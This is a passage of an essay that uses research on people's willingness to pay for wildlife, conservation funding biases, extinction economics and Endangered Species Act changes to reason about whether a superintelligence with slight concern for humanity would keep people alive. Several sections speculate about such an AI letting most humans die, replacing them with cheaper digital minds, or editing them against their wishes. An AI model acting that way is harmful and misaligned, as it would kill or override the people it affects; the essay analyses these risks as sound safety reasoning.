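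Free riding, one of the two causes of the gap, requires several parties. If power were divided among many AIs, each might wait for another to give up the resources needed to keep humans alive. A single superintelligence that controlled everything would have no one else to rely on, and could act on whatever concern it had. Hypothetical bias, the other cause, could arise even with a single AI. A system that tells its developers it would give up resources to protect humans is, like a survey respondent, describing a choice it does not yet face.

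## Whether people pay more to save more

If people care about wild animals for the animals' own sake, they should presumably pay more to save many than to save a few. Surveys have often failed to show this. The tendency to say one would pay about the same however much of a good is at stake is called scope insensitivity. It matters for the argument about superintelligence because an agent that cared slightly about humanity, but was content once it had saved a handful of people, might let nearly everyone else die.

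### The waterfowl experiment

The best-known example came out of the oil spill in Alaska in March 1989, when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. Exxon expected public authorities to use contingent valuation surveys to claim damages for wildlife that most Americans would never see, and it paid for research on whether such surveys were accurate. A team at the Research Triangle Institute proposed checking this by asking people about different numbers of birds and seeing whether the amounts they would pay differed.

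For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues surveyed 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia in May and June 1991. Respondents read that migratory waterfowl were dying in waste-oil ponds along the Central Flyway. This migration route does not cross Georgia, so few respondents were likely to hunt or watch these birds. They also read that new regulations would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and that oil companies would pass on the cost through higher prices. They then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year.

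Each person received at random one of three versions, which differed only in how many birds the netting would save each year: 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. The versions described these numbers as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" of the flyway's 8.5 million waterfowl.

About 400 people completed each version. The team discarded 29% of the answers, including protest answers, blanks, and sums over a quarter of the respondent's income. The remaining answers gave these results.

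| Birds saved each year | Usable answers | Mean offer | Median offer | Mean offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

The mean offer was $8 higher for saving a hundred times as many birds, and no two versions of the survey differed by a statistically significant amount. Individual offers ranged from $0 to $1,550, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference of $30. But even $30 would be a small increase for a hundred times as many birds.

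Exxon stood to pay less if courts distrusted such surveys, and the team was responding to a list of research topics that Exxon had circulated. That is a reason for caution, although Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass and was surprised by the result. Many of the method's defenders had interests too, since they were consultants for the State of Alaska, as Whitehead (2024) notes in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*. In 1993 the panel of economists that had accepted existence value in principle cited the waterfowl experiment and called for future surveys to show that people's answers changed with the amount of damage.

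### Why the offers barely rose

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had raised the problem several years earlier. Citing a telephone survey about fishing lakes, he reported that people in Ontario would pay "almost as much for any one region as for all Ontario together". In *Valuing public goods*, Kahneman and Knetsch (1992) explained this as the purchase of moral satisfaction. On this view, people are paying for the good feeling of contributing to a worthy cause, which they can get as easily from helping 2,000 birds as from helping 200,000.

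In their own experiment, they asked three groups what they would pay for better rescue equipment and trained staff. The group asked only about this offered an average of $123. The group that had first put a price on disaster preparedness in general offered $75, and the group that had started with environmental services as a whole offered $14, about a ninth of the first group's offer.

The economist Richard Carson disputes what this shows. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997), he points out that economic theory predicts lower offers for items further down a list, because people who have just agreed to buy one thing have less money left and may need the next one less. He adds that few people asked about "environmental services" would have guessed that the phrase included disaster preparedness.

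Another explanation is that people judge by a typical example. They picture one bird soaked in oil, and their offer reflects how strongly they feel about that bird. This mental picture is the same in all three versions of the survey, so the offers are similar.

The offers are hard to explain by supposing that people value each additional bird less than the one before. The mean offers imply that the first 2,000 birds were worth 4 cents each and the next 198,000 about 0.004 cents each. The value of a bird would have had to fall a thousandfold after people had saved one in every 4,250 of the flyway's waterfowl. Valuing additional birds less is sensible if people mainly want the species to survive, since even the loss of 200,000 birds would have left 98% of the waterfowl. But anyone who cared only about the species' survival had little reason to offer $80 for 2,000 birds.

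Some of the shoppers may have estimated what a programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them, as many people did when Desvousges and colleagues tested early versions of their questionnaires. Netting a pond costs the same however many birds would have landed on it, so these people had no reason to offer more for 200,000 birds. Others in the tests worried that children might fall into the ponds. The team added a sentence about value and told respondents that the ponds were in remote places, but some may still have estimated the cost.

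### Carson's reply

Carson argues that scope insensitivity is a fault of particular surveys and that good design can generally avoid it. He notes that Kahneman and Knetsch never published a statistical test of the claim about Ontario's lakes. Kahneman's graph implies that people would pay about 50% more for all the lakes in Ontario than for those in Muskoka, a small part of the province. Carson reasonably objects to calling this "only slightly higher".

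He also collected more than 30 studies in which different people answered different versions of a survey, as in the waterfowl experiment. In each, people offered significantly more for a larger good in at least one comparison. By his count, 19 involved things that people value largely without using them, including spotted owls and a lower risk of extinction for sea turtles in North Carolina. These results refute the claim that people always ignore quantity, but they do not show how often people ignore it, since researchers may be less likely to publish a survey whose answers make no sense.

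In *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation*, Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues (2001) counted 22 studies in Carson's review. In four of them, the amount people were willing to pay did not change with the amount of the good on offer, and two others gave mixed results. They found even a few exceptions troubling, and compared them to dropping five rocks and seeing one land on the ceiling.

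Carson traces the failures to several mistakes in survey design. People may doubt that an ambitious programme would work. In a Kentucky survey, respondents offered less to preserve all of the state's horse farms than to preserve 75% of them, probably because they didn't believe anyone could save them all. People may also assume a small programme does more than the researcher intends. If a habitat contains five endangered species, people who are told that buying it will protect two of them may reason that it will protect the other three as well. Or they may judge size by a different measure. In the waterfowl survey, someone who looked at the percentages instead of the numbers of birds would have seen three small and rather similar figures. Telephone and mall surveys make such misunderstandings more likely because people answer in a hurry.

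Heberlein and colleagues suggest that caring more about a part than about the whole can be reasonable. They surveyed property owners in northern Wisconsin about a well-known chain of lakes and about all 2,300-plus lakes in two counties. Someone who swims in the chain and never thinks about the other lakes may have little reason to pay extra for them.

Carson concedes that the waterfowl experiment probably counts against him, if one accepts evidence from a quick mall survey. Using figures that left out the highest and lowest 10% of offers, he found that people would pay about $8 more for each additional 1% of the flyway's birds. He also reanalysed a smaller version of the experiment, in which 87 people thought aloud as they answered. The mean offers were $84, $62 and $122, from the smallest number of birds to the largest. After he removed the two largest answers, the means became $54, $62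 and $88, which rise with the number of birds. Two people out of 87 could change the order, so the survey was too small to settle much. Even without their answers, the mean offer rose by less than two-thirds while the number of birds rose a hundredfold.

### How much more is enough

An increase can be statistically significant and still be far too small to make sense. The 1993 panel warned against "inadequate responsiveness" to the size of the damage, but most researchers tested only whether there was any response. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, looked for studies that let them judge the size of the response, and found three. In two, people's offers did not vary enough. The third passed the usual test, but they argued that its response was also too small and that diminishing value could not explain the shortfall.

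They recommended using the adding-up test more widely. Researchers divide a programme into parts and ask people what they would pay for each part if they already had the earlier ones. These amounts should add up to what people would pay for the whole programme. If they add up to much more, people are probably paying for the idea of helping each time they are asked.

Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, whose study had passed the usual test, rejected the criticism in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016). They replied that their critics had misread the survey's scenarios and that nobody could apply these criteria to the survey. If they are right, only two of the studies can be judged for adequacy, and both did badly.

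Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, considers the adding-up test flawed and proposes using scope elasticity instead, which is the percentage by which willingness to pay rises when the quantity of the good rises by 1%. An elasticity of zero means people ignore quantity, and one means their offers rise in proportion to it. Whitehead expects values between zero and one, and the studies he examined fell within the range he considered plausible.

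Critics writing in a book funded by the oil company BP suggested 0.2 or 0.5 as a possible minimum. Whitehead, who had worked for the State of Florida on its case against BP, replied in a later review of the book that these thresholds have no objective basis. He is right, but a standard that almost any positive number would meet is not very informative either.

Elasticity is still useful for comparing results. The mean offers in the waterfowl experiment imply an elasticity of only about 0.02. In another survey sponsored by Exxon, the economist Peter Diamond and colleagues asked people about wilderness areas in the Rocky Mountains. According to Carson's figures, people offered $29 to protect one large area and $79 to protect all 57, which together cover about ten times as much land. That implies an elasticity of about 0.44. People clearly took some account of size, but they offered much less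 per acre to protect all the areas than to protect one.

Recent work has not resolved the dispute. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, reanalysed 51 studies that asked people yes/no questions about a single price. Nine of the comparisons they could repeat were tests of scope, and only four of these showed a significant difference under one standard way of calculating average willingness to pay. Across all 52 comparisons, including those about health risks and payment schedules, the share with significant differences ranged from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters, depending on the method of calculation. They warn against treating these results as a verdict on contingent valuation, because more suitable statistical models might find clearer differences in the same data. They also cite a study that found no response to scope in people's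 answers to a single yes/no question, but did find one in their answers to a series of questions.

### What the same patterns would mean in an AI

These surveys are evidence about people, not about what an AI would want, and an AI might well be more consistent than the people who answered them. But the answers show several forms that a slight concern can take, and we can work out what each would mean for humans.

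Suppose a superintelligence would give up a certain amount of its resources to keep 8,000 people alive. Eight billion is a million times as many. If its concern had the same elasticity as the offers in the waterfowl experiment, it would give up only about a third more to keep all eight billion alive. It would let most people die unless keeping them alive took less than that extra third. With the elasticity from the wilderness survey, it would give up over 400 times as much for everyone, and with an elasticity of one, a million times as much. No survey has tested differences in quantity this large, so these figures only illustrate how much the result depends on the elasticity.

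An AI that valued only the existence of the human species might get everything it wanted from a few thousand healthy people, so keeping only that many need not be a mistake. Conservationists aim for something similar when they protect a few populations of a species instead of restoring it everywhere, as in the cheapest option that Ward and colleagues costed. The comparison with conservation therefore gives more reason to expect that humanity would survive than that most living people would.

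An AI that wanted the satisfaction of having done good would be even less dependable. In Kahneman and Knetsch's experiment, people offered much less for rescue equipment after considering other worthy causes. An AI with a similar motive might satisfy it by preserving whales or old buildings, and then have little interest in helping humans.

An AI whose concern rose in proportion to the number of people would not be satisfied with saving a token few, since the last billion people would count for as much as the first. But if it wanted as many happy minds as possible, it would have a reason to create whichever minds took the fewest resources. These might be digital minds much simpler than ours, and it might be able to run a great many of them on the energy that one human body needs. Humans would then be using resources that could support more happy minds, and the AI might replace them even though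 it cared about every one of them.

Humans would be safest if the AI cared more when more beings were at stake, but counted only beings that already existed. Christiano's definition of kindness has this restriction, because it refers to helping existing agents get what they want. Human concern for animals may have it too. Diamond proposed a stricter test of scope for the waterfowl survey, and other economists objected that it treated saving birds from oil as equivalent to adding the same number of new birds to the population. Many people would see a difference, because adding new birds doesn't help the existing ones.

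## Which species people choose to save

People who care about wildlife care about some species far more than others. They spend heavily on eagles and elephants and very little on snails, and they pay to eradicate a few species. A superintelligence with a humanlike concern for weaker beings might therefore not extend that concern to humans, or might preserve them only under certain conditions. Much would depend on whether it saw humans more the way people see pandas or the way they see malaria mosquitoes.

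### Where the money goes

Guénard, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported*, checked which species received the nearly $2 billion in their sample of projects and how close to extinction those species were, according to the Red List. Vertebrates received 82.9% of the money, as Down To Earth reports. Plants and invertebrates received 6.6% each, and fungi and algae less than 0.2%. Birds and mammals received 85% of the vertebrate money. Amphibians got under 3%, although they make up a quarter of threatened vertebrate species, as Andy Green points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conservation efforts focus on a few popular species* (2025).

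Within each group, a few animals received most of the money. Large mammals are about a third of mammal species but received 86% of the mammal funding, roughly twelve times as much per species as small mammals such as bats and rodents. Seven species of sea turtle received 87% of the money for reptiles, according to the University of Hong Kong, although more than a thousand lizards and snakes are threatened. Faunalytics' *You Win Some, You Lose Many* reports that 47 species received nearly 40% of the funding for single-species projects, an average of almost $9 million each.

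About 94% of threatened species received nothing from these projects, while 29% of the money went to species of "least concern", the Red List's safest category. Grey wolves and brown bears, both in that category, had more than 500 projects. An animal that is safe worldwide can be close to disappearing from a particular country, so this money was not necessarily wasted. But restoring a country's bears is a different goal from preventing extinctions.

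The sample behind the 94% figure omits many local projects and much work on habitats, as Butler (2025) notes in *The bias in saving nature*, so a frog with no project of its own may still live in a well-run national park. Simkins, Sutherland and colleagues (2025), in *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species*, searched the Red List's records on 67,217 animal species and found at least one conservation measure for 58.7% of the threatened ones. This was usually a protected area where the species might occur, which may not help it much. *Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity* found that protected areas cover too little of the habitat of 91% of threatened species. Most threatened animals in well-studied groups thus seem to get some benefit from conservation, but few benefit from efforts to save their species in particular.

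### What attracts American spending

In *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* (1996), the economists Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman used US agencies' reported spending on each species to study how governments choose which ones to save. They found that "visceral" characteristics, such as an animal's size and whether people would consider it a higher form of life, influenced spending much more than "scientific" ones, such as how endangered it was and whether it was the only species in its genus.

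*Patterns of behavior in biodiversity preservation*, an earlier version of this work, reports that agencies spent more on animals at lower risk of extinction than on those at higher risk. Bald eagles, Florida scrub jays and grizzly bears received a great deal of attention although they were in relatively little danger. The spending may partly explain the lower risk, since an animal should be safer after agencies have spent years looking after it.

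Federal agencies favored much the same species as the public. High Country News describes a survey by Donald Coursey of the University of Chicago, who asked Americans how important it was to save each of 247 endangered or threatened animals. They ranked bald eagles, whooping cranes and grizzly bears highest, and rats, bats, beetles and mussels lowest. The government spent nearly $5 million on the recovery of each Florida panther and little or nothing on the Tooth Cave spider.

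A later study, *Noah's Ark in a Warming World*, gives a more favourable picture of the officials. Moore, Stokes and colleagues used spending data from 1993 to 2016 and considered over 64,000 North American species and subspecies, compared with 511 in the 1996 paper. They found that the government was much more likely to list a species for protection if it was close to extinction. Spending was about 15% higher for each step up the Fish and Wildlife Service's three-point scale of threat. Agencies did not clearly favour mammals over fish or frogs, but they strongly favoured vertebrates over other species. Other things being equal, a listed invertebrate typically received less than a fifth as much money as a listed amphibian.

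Some of the apparent favouritism also has little to do with affection. Four kinds of salmon and the steelhead trout, which people catch and sell, accounted for about 40% of the spending that Moore and colleagues tabulated. Practical obstacles matter too. *Too threatened to try*, a study of research on rays and skates, found that scientists paid less attention to the most endangered species unless they were easy to reach or charismatic, possibly because very rare animals are hard to study. A superintelligence would face fewer such obstacles, so its neglect would be better evidence of what it wanted.

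### Weitzman's Noah's Ark rule

Metrick told Harvard Magazine (1999) that Americans were "not paying enough attention to unique or truly endangered species". To say how much attention would be enough, one needs a standard, and Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, proposed one. He imagined a Noah with a limited budget who decides how far to raise each species' chance of survival. Noah wants the survivors to be diverse, and he also wants them to be species that people value. Working out his best policy exactly is difficult, but a simple ranking comes close to it:

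R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

R is the priority of a species. D is its distinctiveness, which one can measure by how long ago it last shared an ancestor with its nearest living relative. U is the direct value people get from it, including both the cuteness of pandas and the usefulness of goats (Marginal Revolution, *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem*, 2019). ΔP is how much a project would raise the species' chance of survival, and C is the project's cost. Noah funds species in descending order of R until he runs out of money.

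Suppose an agency could help either a popular bear with several close relatives or an obscure frog with none.

| | Bear | Frog |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness (D) | 1 | 4 |
| Direct value to people (U) | 9 | 1 |
| Rise in chance of survival (ΔP) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Cost in millions of dollars (C) | 10 | 2 |
| Priority (R) | 0.1 | 0.5 |

People value the bear nine times as much as the frog, but a dollar spent on the frog does five times as much good. With $10 million, the agency should spend $2 million on the frog and put the other $8 million towards the bear. With only $2 million, it should spend it all on the frog.

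Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014) explain in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact* that the best policy always protects some species fully, at most one partially, and the rest not at all. They also show that the order of priority can change when species affect one another. For example, if one animal eats another, protecting the prey may be the best way to keep both.

Weitzman's rule allows people to favor bears over frogs, because U can reflect any preference they have. Under the rule, spending heavily on a popular animal that is already safe is a mistake, because the money barely raises its chance of survival (ΔP is close to zero). The bald eagle and the grizzly bear look like examples of that mistake.

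A superintelligence would probably apply its values more consistently than American wildlife agencies do, which could help or harm humans. If it valued humans moderately and could save them using few resources, they would rank high among its priorities. But a consistent agent with limited resources protects things in order of priority instead of giving some protection to everything it values slightly. If an AI set aside a fixed amount of resources for all the things it mildly wished to keep, and those ranked above humanity used it up, humans would get nothing.

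### Species that people would rather remove

Many people would put U well below zero for a few species, such as the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle, deer and occasionally people. Governments fight it by rearing vast numbers of the flies, sterilising them with radiation and dropping them from planes, so that wild females mate with sterile males and leave no offspring. This cleared the fly from North America and, for a time, from Central America.

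The screwworm has since returned. After confirming it in South Texas, officials set up quarantine zones and released millions of sterile flies (Vasquez, 2026, *Here's what officials are doing to stop the spread*). Later in June, Republicans and Democrats agreed that the country was producing far too few sterile flies (Birenbaum, 2026, *USDA races to breed sterile flies to combat screwworm in Texas*). At the end of November, the screwworm was spreading across the Southwest and sterile flies were still in short supply (Davies, 2026, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest*).

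A more drastic option is to eliminate the species everywhere. *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, 2025), a *Science* paper by ethicists, biologists and social scientists, considers whether that would be right. Scientists have already bred a strain whose female larvae die unless they receive the antibiotic tetracycline. Its fertile males would pass the trait on, so their daughters would die in the wild. Researchers might eventually add a gene drive, a genetic mechanism that makes nearly all offspring inherit a trait, so that the trait spreads over many generations.

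Most of the group found the case for eradicating the screwworm compelling, because it causes great suffering and its disappearance from North America did no known large-scale ecological harm. But the group concluded that deliberate extinction is acceptable "only extremely rarely", and their reluctance is clear in the other two cases they considered.

Malaria kills more than half a million people a year, so the argument for eradicating the mosquitoes that carry it is arguably even stronger. But Kaebnick and colleagues think people don't have to drive the mosquitoes extinct, because eliminating the malaria parasite would be enough. Bed nets, better health care and vaccines would help, and so might a gene drive that made the mosquitoes unable to carry the parasite. The third case was rats and mice, which threaten rare birds on islands where people introduced the rodents. Some researchers want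 to use gene drives to remove them from those islands, but Kaebnick and colleagues knew of nobody who would accept more than a negligible risk of wiping out the species worldwide.

Conservationists have been less careful with parasites. While rescuing some endangered animals, they have eradicated mites and insects, such as the condor louse, that could live only on those animals. Many conservation ethicists hold that all species have equal value in themselves. Kaebnick and colleagues acknowledge that people may be willing to destroy screwworms partly because they dislike parasites, or because of an old idea that some creatures rank lower than others.

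### Whether an AI would keep humans as they are

Yudkowsky and Soares think that other values affect people's concern for nature. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that people campaign for pandas while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out in obscurity. They also doubt that people with unlimited technology would leave screwworms, or wasps whose larvae eat their way out of living prey, exactly as they are. People might at least make the larvae anaesthetise their hosts, or have the insects lay their eggs in plants instead. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI might likewise edit the humans it kept, because it might find some human states of mind just as abhorrent.

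The funding data support the claim that other values influence human concern. The claim about editing has less support, since it relies on technology that nobody has, and conservationists generally try to keep the wild animals they admire as they are. Still, the proposal to alter malaria mosquitoes shows that editing can be the merciful choice when people want to stop a species doing harm without destroying it. Breeders have also reshaped dogs and cattle, which live closer to people than pandas do. People may disagree about whether edited humans would count as preserved, but an AI could easily want changes that those humans would refuse.

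Neglect is a different danger, and humans are less exposed to it than most threatened species. Hardly anyone has heard of the Tooth Cave spider, but an AI trained on human text learns from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people want and fear. It could not overlook humans as people overlook spiders, so the 94% of threatened species without support is a poor estimate of humanity's chance of being ignored. People also tend to favour animals that resemble them, and an AI might find humans more like itself than any other animal, although it might find other AIs even more similar.

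An AI could know a great deal about humans without valuing them. Moore and colleagues measured species' prominence by how often their names appeared in English-language books. Prominence had no detectable effect on whether the government listed a species, and a typical change in how often books used its scientific name was associated with a change of only about $200 a year in spending on the median species. The economics blog econlife describes research on the world's most charismatic animals, which are declining even though people see pictures of them everywhere. The researchers suggested that people assume from this familiarity that the animals are safe. Screwworms and malaria mosquitoes are well known because of the harm they do.

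An AI's familiarity with humans also does not protect them from editing, and could make it more likely. Dog breeders have much more detailed opinions about how dogs should behave than most people have about an obscure snail. An AI that had read most of what humans ever wrote about themselves would have plenty of material for forming opinions about what to change.

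## Why protection fails even when it is cheap

Some species die out because saving them would cost more than people are willing to spend. Those losses are no reason to doubt that a superintelligence would keep humans alive, since it would be so rich that it would barely notice the cost. But people have also lost species they could easily have afforded to save, and greater wealth might not fix whatever went wrong in those cases.

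The latest IUCN Red List, released on 3 December 2026, covers 180,090 species, of which 50,633 are threatened, according to Tierwelt's *Rote Liste* (2026). Fourteen months earlier, IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) reported 172,620 species, of which 48,646 were threatened. The number of threatened species rose by about 2,000 mainly because biologists had assessed more species, and the threatened share stayed at 28%.

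Artensterben's *IUCN Red List 2025* lists 935 known extinctions, about one in 185 of the species then assessed. Extinctions can be added to the Red List long after they happen. Artensterben reports that a July 2026 update added 15 extinct animals, most of which had disappeared decades earlier.

The December release shows how much the causes of decline differ. It includes the first worldwide assessment of freshwater mussels and snails, which found 44% of 5,586 species threatened and 4% already extinct. The main causes are pollution and the removal of water, especially by farms, so saving these animals could be expensive. In the same release, the IUCN moved the sei whale from endangered to vulnerable. The number of mature sei whales has grown from about 15,000 in the mid-1970s to about 45,000, and this mainly required people to stop hunting them.

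### When killing the last animal pays

Whalers killed hundreds of thousands of sei whales in the twentieth century, although their trade depended on whales surviving. One explanation is that nobody owned the whales, so a crew that spared one left it for a rival. Economists call this open access. Swanson (1994), in *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised*, notes that most policies against extinction rest on the open-access explanation.

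The mathematician Colin Clark showed in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973) that ownership might not be enough to protect a species. A sole owner who cared only about profit could sometimes make the most money by killing every animal.

In a simple version of his model, a population of N animals grows by rN(1 − N/K) animals a year. K is the number of animals the habitat can support, and r is the growth rate when animals are few. Growth slows as the habitat fills and stops when N reaches K. The owner makes the same profit on every animal sold and can invest the money at an interest rate of d, the discount rate.

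Keeping one more animal adds r(1 − 2N/K) animals to the population's yearly growth. Selling it instead earns yearly interest equal to d times its value. The owner should therefore keep selling for as long as the interest is worth more than the extra growth. The two are equal at the most profitable stock, N*:

N* = (K/2)(1 − d/r)

If the discount rate d were zero, the owner would keep half of K, the stock at which the population grows fastest. If r is 5%, a discount rate of 3% lowers the best stock to 0.2K. A rate of 5% lowers it to zero, because even a small population grows no faster than money in the bank.

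For example, an owner might start with 100,000 whales, the most the habitat can support, and make $10,000 on each one sold. If the owner keeps 20,000 and sells the rest at once, the sale makes $800 million, which earns $24 million a year at 3% interest. The owner can also sell the 800 whales that the remaining population adds each year, for another $8 million.

| Whales kept | Yearly income at 3% interest | Yearly income at 5% interest |
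|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $27.5 million | $37.5 million |
| 20,000 | $32 million | $48 million |
| None | $30 million | $50 million |

Slow-breeding animals are the most at risk. Sei whales took about 50 years to triple in number, or roughly 2% growth a year, and many investments grow faster than that.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The population follows the growth formula exactly, the discount rate never changes, and the owner gets nothing from a living whale except its offspring. The profit on each whale also stays the same however many the owner sells and however few are left. In reality, 80,000 whales would flood the market. The last few would be scattered across an ocean and might cost more to find than they were worth, in which case hunting would stop before the species died out.

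Sinn (1982) notes that Clark himself stressed that extinction is the best policy only if further conditions hold. Sinn took a similar model by another economist, changed only the assumption about harvesting, and found that even a very slow-growing species should survive. Clark's model therefore proves that extinction can be profitable, but not that it usually is.

The owner's wealth is not in the formula, so a billionaire and a struggling whaler who faced the same interest rate would keep the same number of whales, possibly none. But caring about whales would make a difference. If the owner would pay $100 a year to keep each whale alive, which is 1% of what a dead one brings in, the effect would be the same as lowering the discount rate by one percentage point. The owner would then keep 10,000 whales instead of none at 5% interest, but would still kill them all at 10%.

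A slight concern for a species can save it only when the financial case for destroying it is weak. An AI's patience would matter for the same reason.

Few of the 50,633 threatened species have a market price, but people compare what different uses of land would earn. An owner who cares only about money will clear a forest, along with whatever lives there, if a soybean field would earn more.

### Three small animals in Australia

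The Christmas Island pipistrelle (a small bat), the Bramble Cay melomys (a small rodent) and the Christmas Island forest skink (a lizard) went extinct in Australia between 2009 and 2014. Nobody hunted the bat or the rodent. In *The contribution of policy, law, management, research, and advocacy failings*, Woinarski, Garnett and colleagues (2017) investigated the three extinctions by following the steps of a coroner's inquest, and concluded that all were predictable and probably preventable.

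The pipistrelle lived only on Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean. The government owns almost all of the island, and 63% of it is national park. Biologists considered the bat common until the mid-1980s, but from the mid-1990s they recorded a rapid, steady decline. They suspected introduced predators, perhaps a giant centipede or a snake, but never confirmed it. In 2008, the government's main environmental grant programme rejected an application to investigate the cause.

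The bat's 2004 recovery plan did not mention captive breeding, because the planners assumed that their other measures would work. By 2008, researchers were asking the government to start a captive colony, and they formally requested one in January 2009. The government agreed six months later, when there was probably one bat left. Nobody could catch it, and the monitoring team last recorded it on 26 August 2009.

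The melomys lived on a five-hectare island in the Torres Strait that rises at most three metres above the sea. Several hundred lived there in the late 1970s and about 90 in 1998. Researchers recorded only 12 in 2004, and the last reported sighting was in 2009. Storm surges probably killed the last of them, and the melomys may be the first species to die out because of rising seas caused by climate change.

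Keeping some melomys in captivity or on a safer island was an obvious precaution. But Queensland's environment department, or perhaps one or two key people in it, refused to accept any recovery plan that included captive breeding. The national government gave way, and the 2008 plan left it out. Woinarski and colleagues found no record that anyone ever acted to conserve the species. In 2013, four years after the last reported sighting, the national government rejected an application to fund the first substantial project to study and conserve it.

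The forest skink fared no better. An employee of the national environment department tried to nominate it as a threatened species in 2006, but a superior told them not to. The government finally listed it in January 2014, four months before the last captive skink died.

Delay did the most obvious harm to the pipistrelle, although a colony begun in January 2009 might also have come too late. With the melomys, the officials who blocked captive breeding did not have to answer for the result. Australia's environment minister was responsible for threatened species in general, but no law required anyone to carry out a recovery plan or made it an offence to let a species die out. Wildlife Australia (2017) points out that no one had to review an extinction or decide who was to blame.

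Lindy Lumsden, the researcher who first documented the pipistrelle's decline, campaigned for it with the Australasian Bat Society. The melomys had no such advocate, and hardly anyone outside the government knew it was in trouble, since nobody published the survey results.

Woinarski and colleagues compared each case with 15 standards of good practice. Only two shortcomings were probably major causes of all three extinctions. Funding was lacking, and the public had no part in the decisions.

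The sums were probably small, however. McCarthy and colleagues' estimates imply a cost of very roughly $200,000 a year for a typical threatened species other than a bird. Australian governments were spending A$122 million a year on threatened species by 2018/19. They could easily have afforded to save the melomys, but the same was true of many other species. Protecting all of Australia's more than 1,600 threatened species at $200,000 each would cost over $330 million a year, and Ward and colleagues' estimates are much higher. An official may reject one cheap project because hundreds of others are competing for the same budget.

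Conservation biologists judged in hindsight that these extinctions were preventable, though nobody knows for certain what killed the bats or the skinks. The survival of two other Christmas Island lizard species in captivity supports their judgment. The environment department began breeding them after losing the pipistrelle and the skink. Both species then vanished from the wild, but the captive animals were still doing well when Woinarski and colleagues wrote. The UNSW Centre for Ecosystem Science (2018) also told a Senate committee that Australia was failing to slow extinctions despite having much of the necessary knowledge and capacity.

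### How American protection came undone

Woinarski and colleagues wanted Australian law to make preventing extinction an explicit aim. The United States has had such a law, the Endangered Species Act, since 1973. Section 7 requires federal agencies to ensure that nothing they do, fund or authorise is likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species. Section 9 prohibits anyone from "taking" a listed animal, which includes killing or harming it.

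The Supreme Court enforced the first of these rules strictly in *TVA v. Hill* (1978). It stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority from completing the nearly finished Tellico Dam because the dam would have destroyed the only known habitat of the snail darter, a small fish. Later that year, Congress created a committee that could exempt projects from the rule. People call it the "God Squad" because it can decide whether a species lives or dies.

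The committee refused to exempt the dam, as The Lens' *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ blocks endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico* (2026) recounts. Its members doubted that the dam was worth finishing, even ignoring the snail darter. Congress exempted it anyway through a provision in a 1979 spending bill. If the committee was right about the economics, saving the fish's habitat would have saved the country money. The species survived because biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers and because there were other populations, which were discovered later.

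The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) explains how exemptions normally work. Six federal officials and one person from each affected state consider the application. They must find, among other things, that the project has no reasonable alternative and that it matters to a region or the nation. The committee granted only two exemptions before 2026, one for a dam in Wyoming in 1979 and one for logging in the Oregon forests of the northern spotted owl in 1992.

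On 31 March 2026, the committee granted a much broader exemption, for oil and gas production in the Gulf of Mexico. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had argued that environmentalists' lawsuits threatened the country's energy supply while it was at war with Iran (Brown 2026, *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*). The Act requires the committee to grant any exemption that the defense secretary finds necessary for national security, and the committee's members said this left them no discretion (E&E News, *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections*).

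The species most at risk is Rice's whale. Government scientists estimated in 2022 that 51 remained. In 2025, the National Marine Fisheries Service found that oil and gas activities could jeopardise the species' survival without precautions, including measures to stop ships from hitting the whales. Oil companies had been following the required measures, and production had continued. The precautions therefore do not seem to have reduced production much, although Hegseth said he worried that lawsuits would disrupt it later.

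The exemption covers existing leases and new ones issued through 2029. Some safeguards remain because agencies had adopted them separately and another law also protects marine mammals. Several groups have sued to overturn the exemption.

The government has also narrowed the rule against taking animals. For decades, the Fish and Wildlife Service interpreted "harm" to include serious damage to habitat that killed or injured wildlife by disrupting essential behaviour. The Supreme Court upheld this interpretation in 1995, as the law firm Mitchell Williams notes. In April 2025, the Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service proposed removing the definition. They published the final rule, *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (Federal Register, 2026), on 14 July, with an effective date of 14 September.

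Under the new rule, the two agencies no longer treat habitat damage in itself as a prohibited "take". The Department of the Interior (2026) argues that this restores the Act's original intent and reduces the burden on landowners. Opponents had filed three lawsuits by 17 July, according to National Law Review's *Habitat Modification is No Longer Prohibited "Take" Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026). Federal agencies still have to protect habitat under Section 7, so the change matters most for private projects that need no federal permit or funding.

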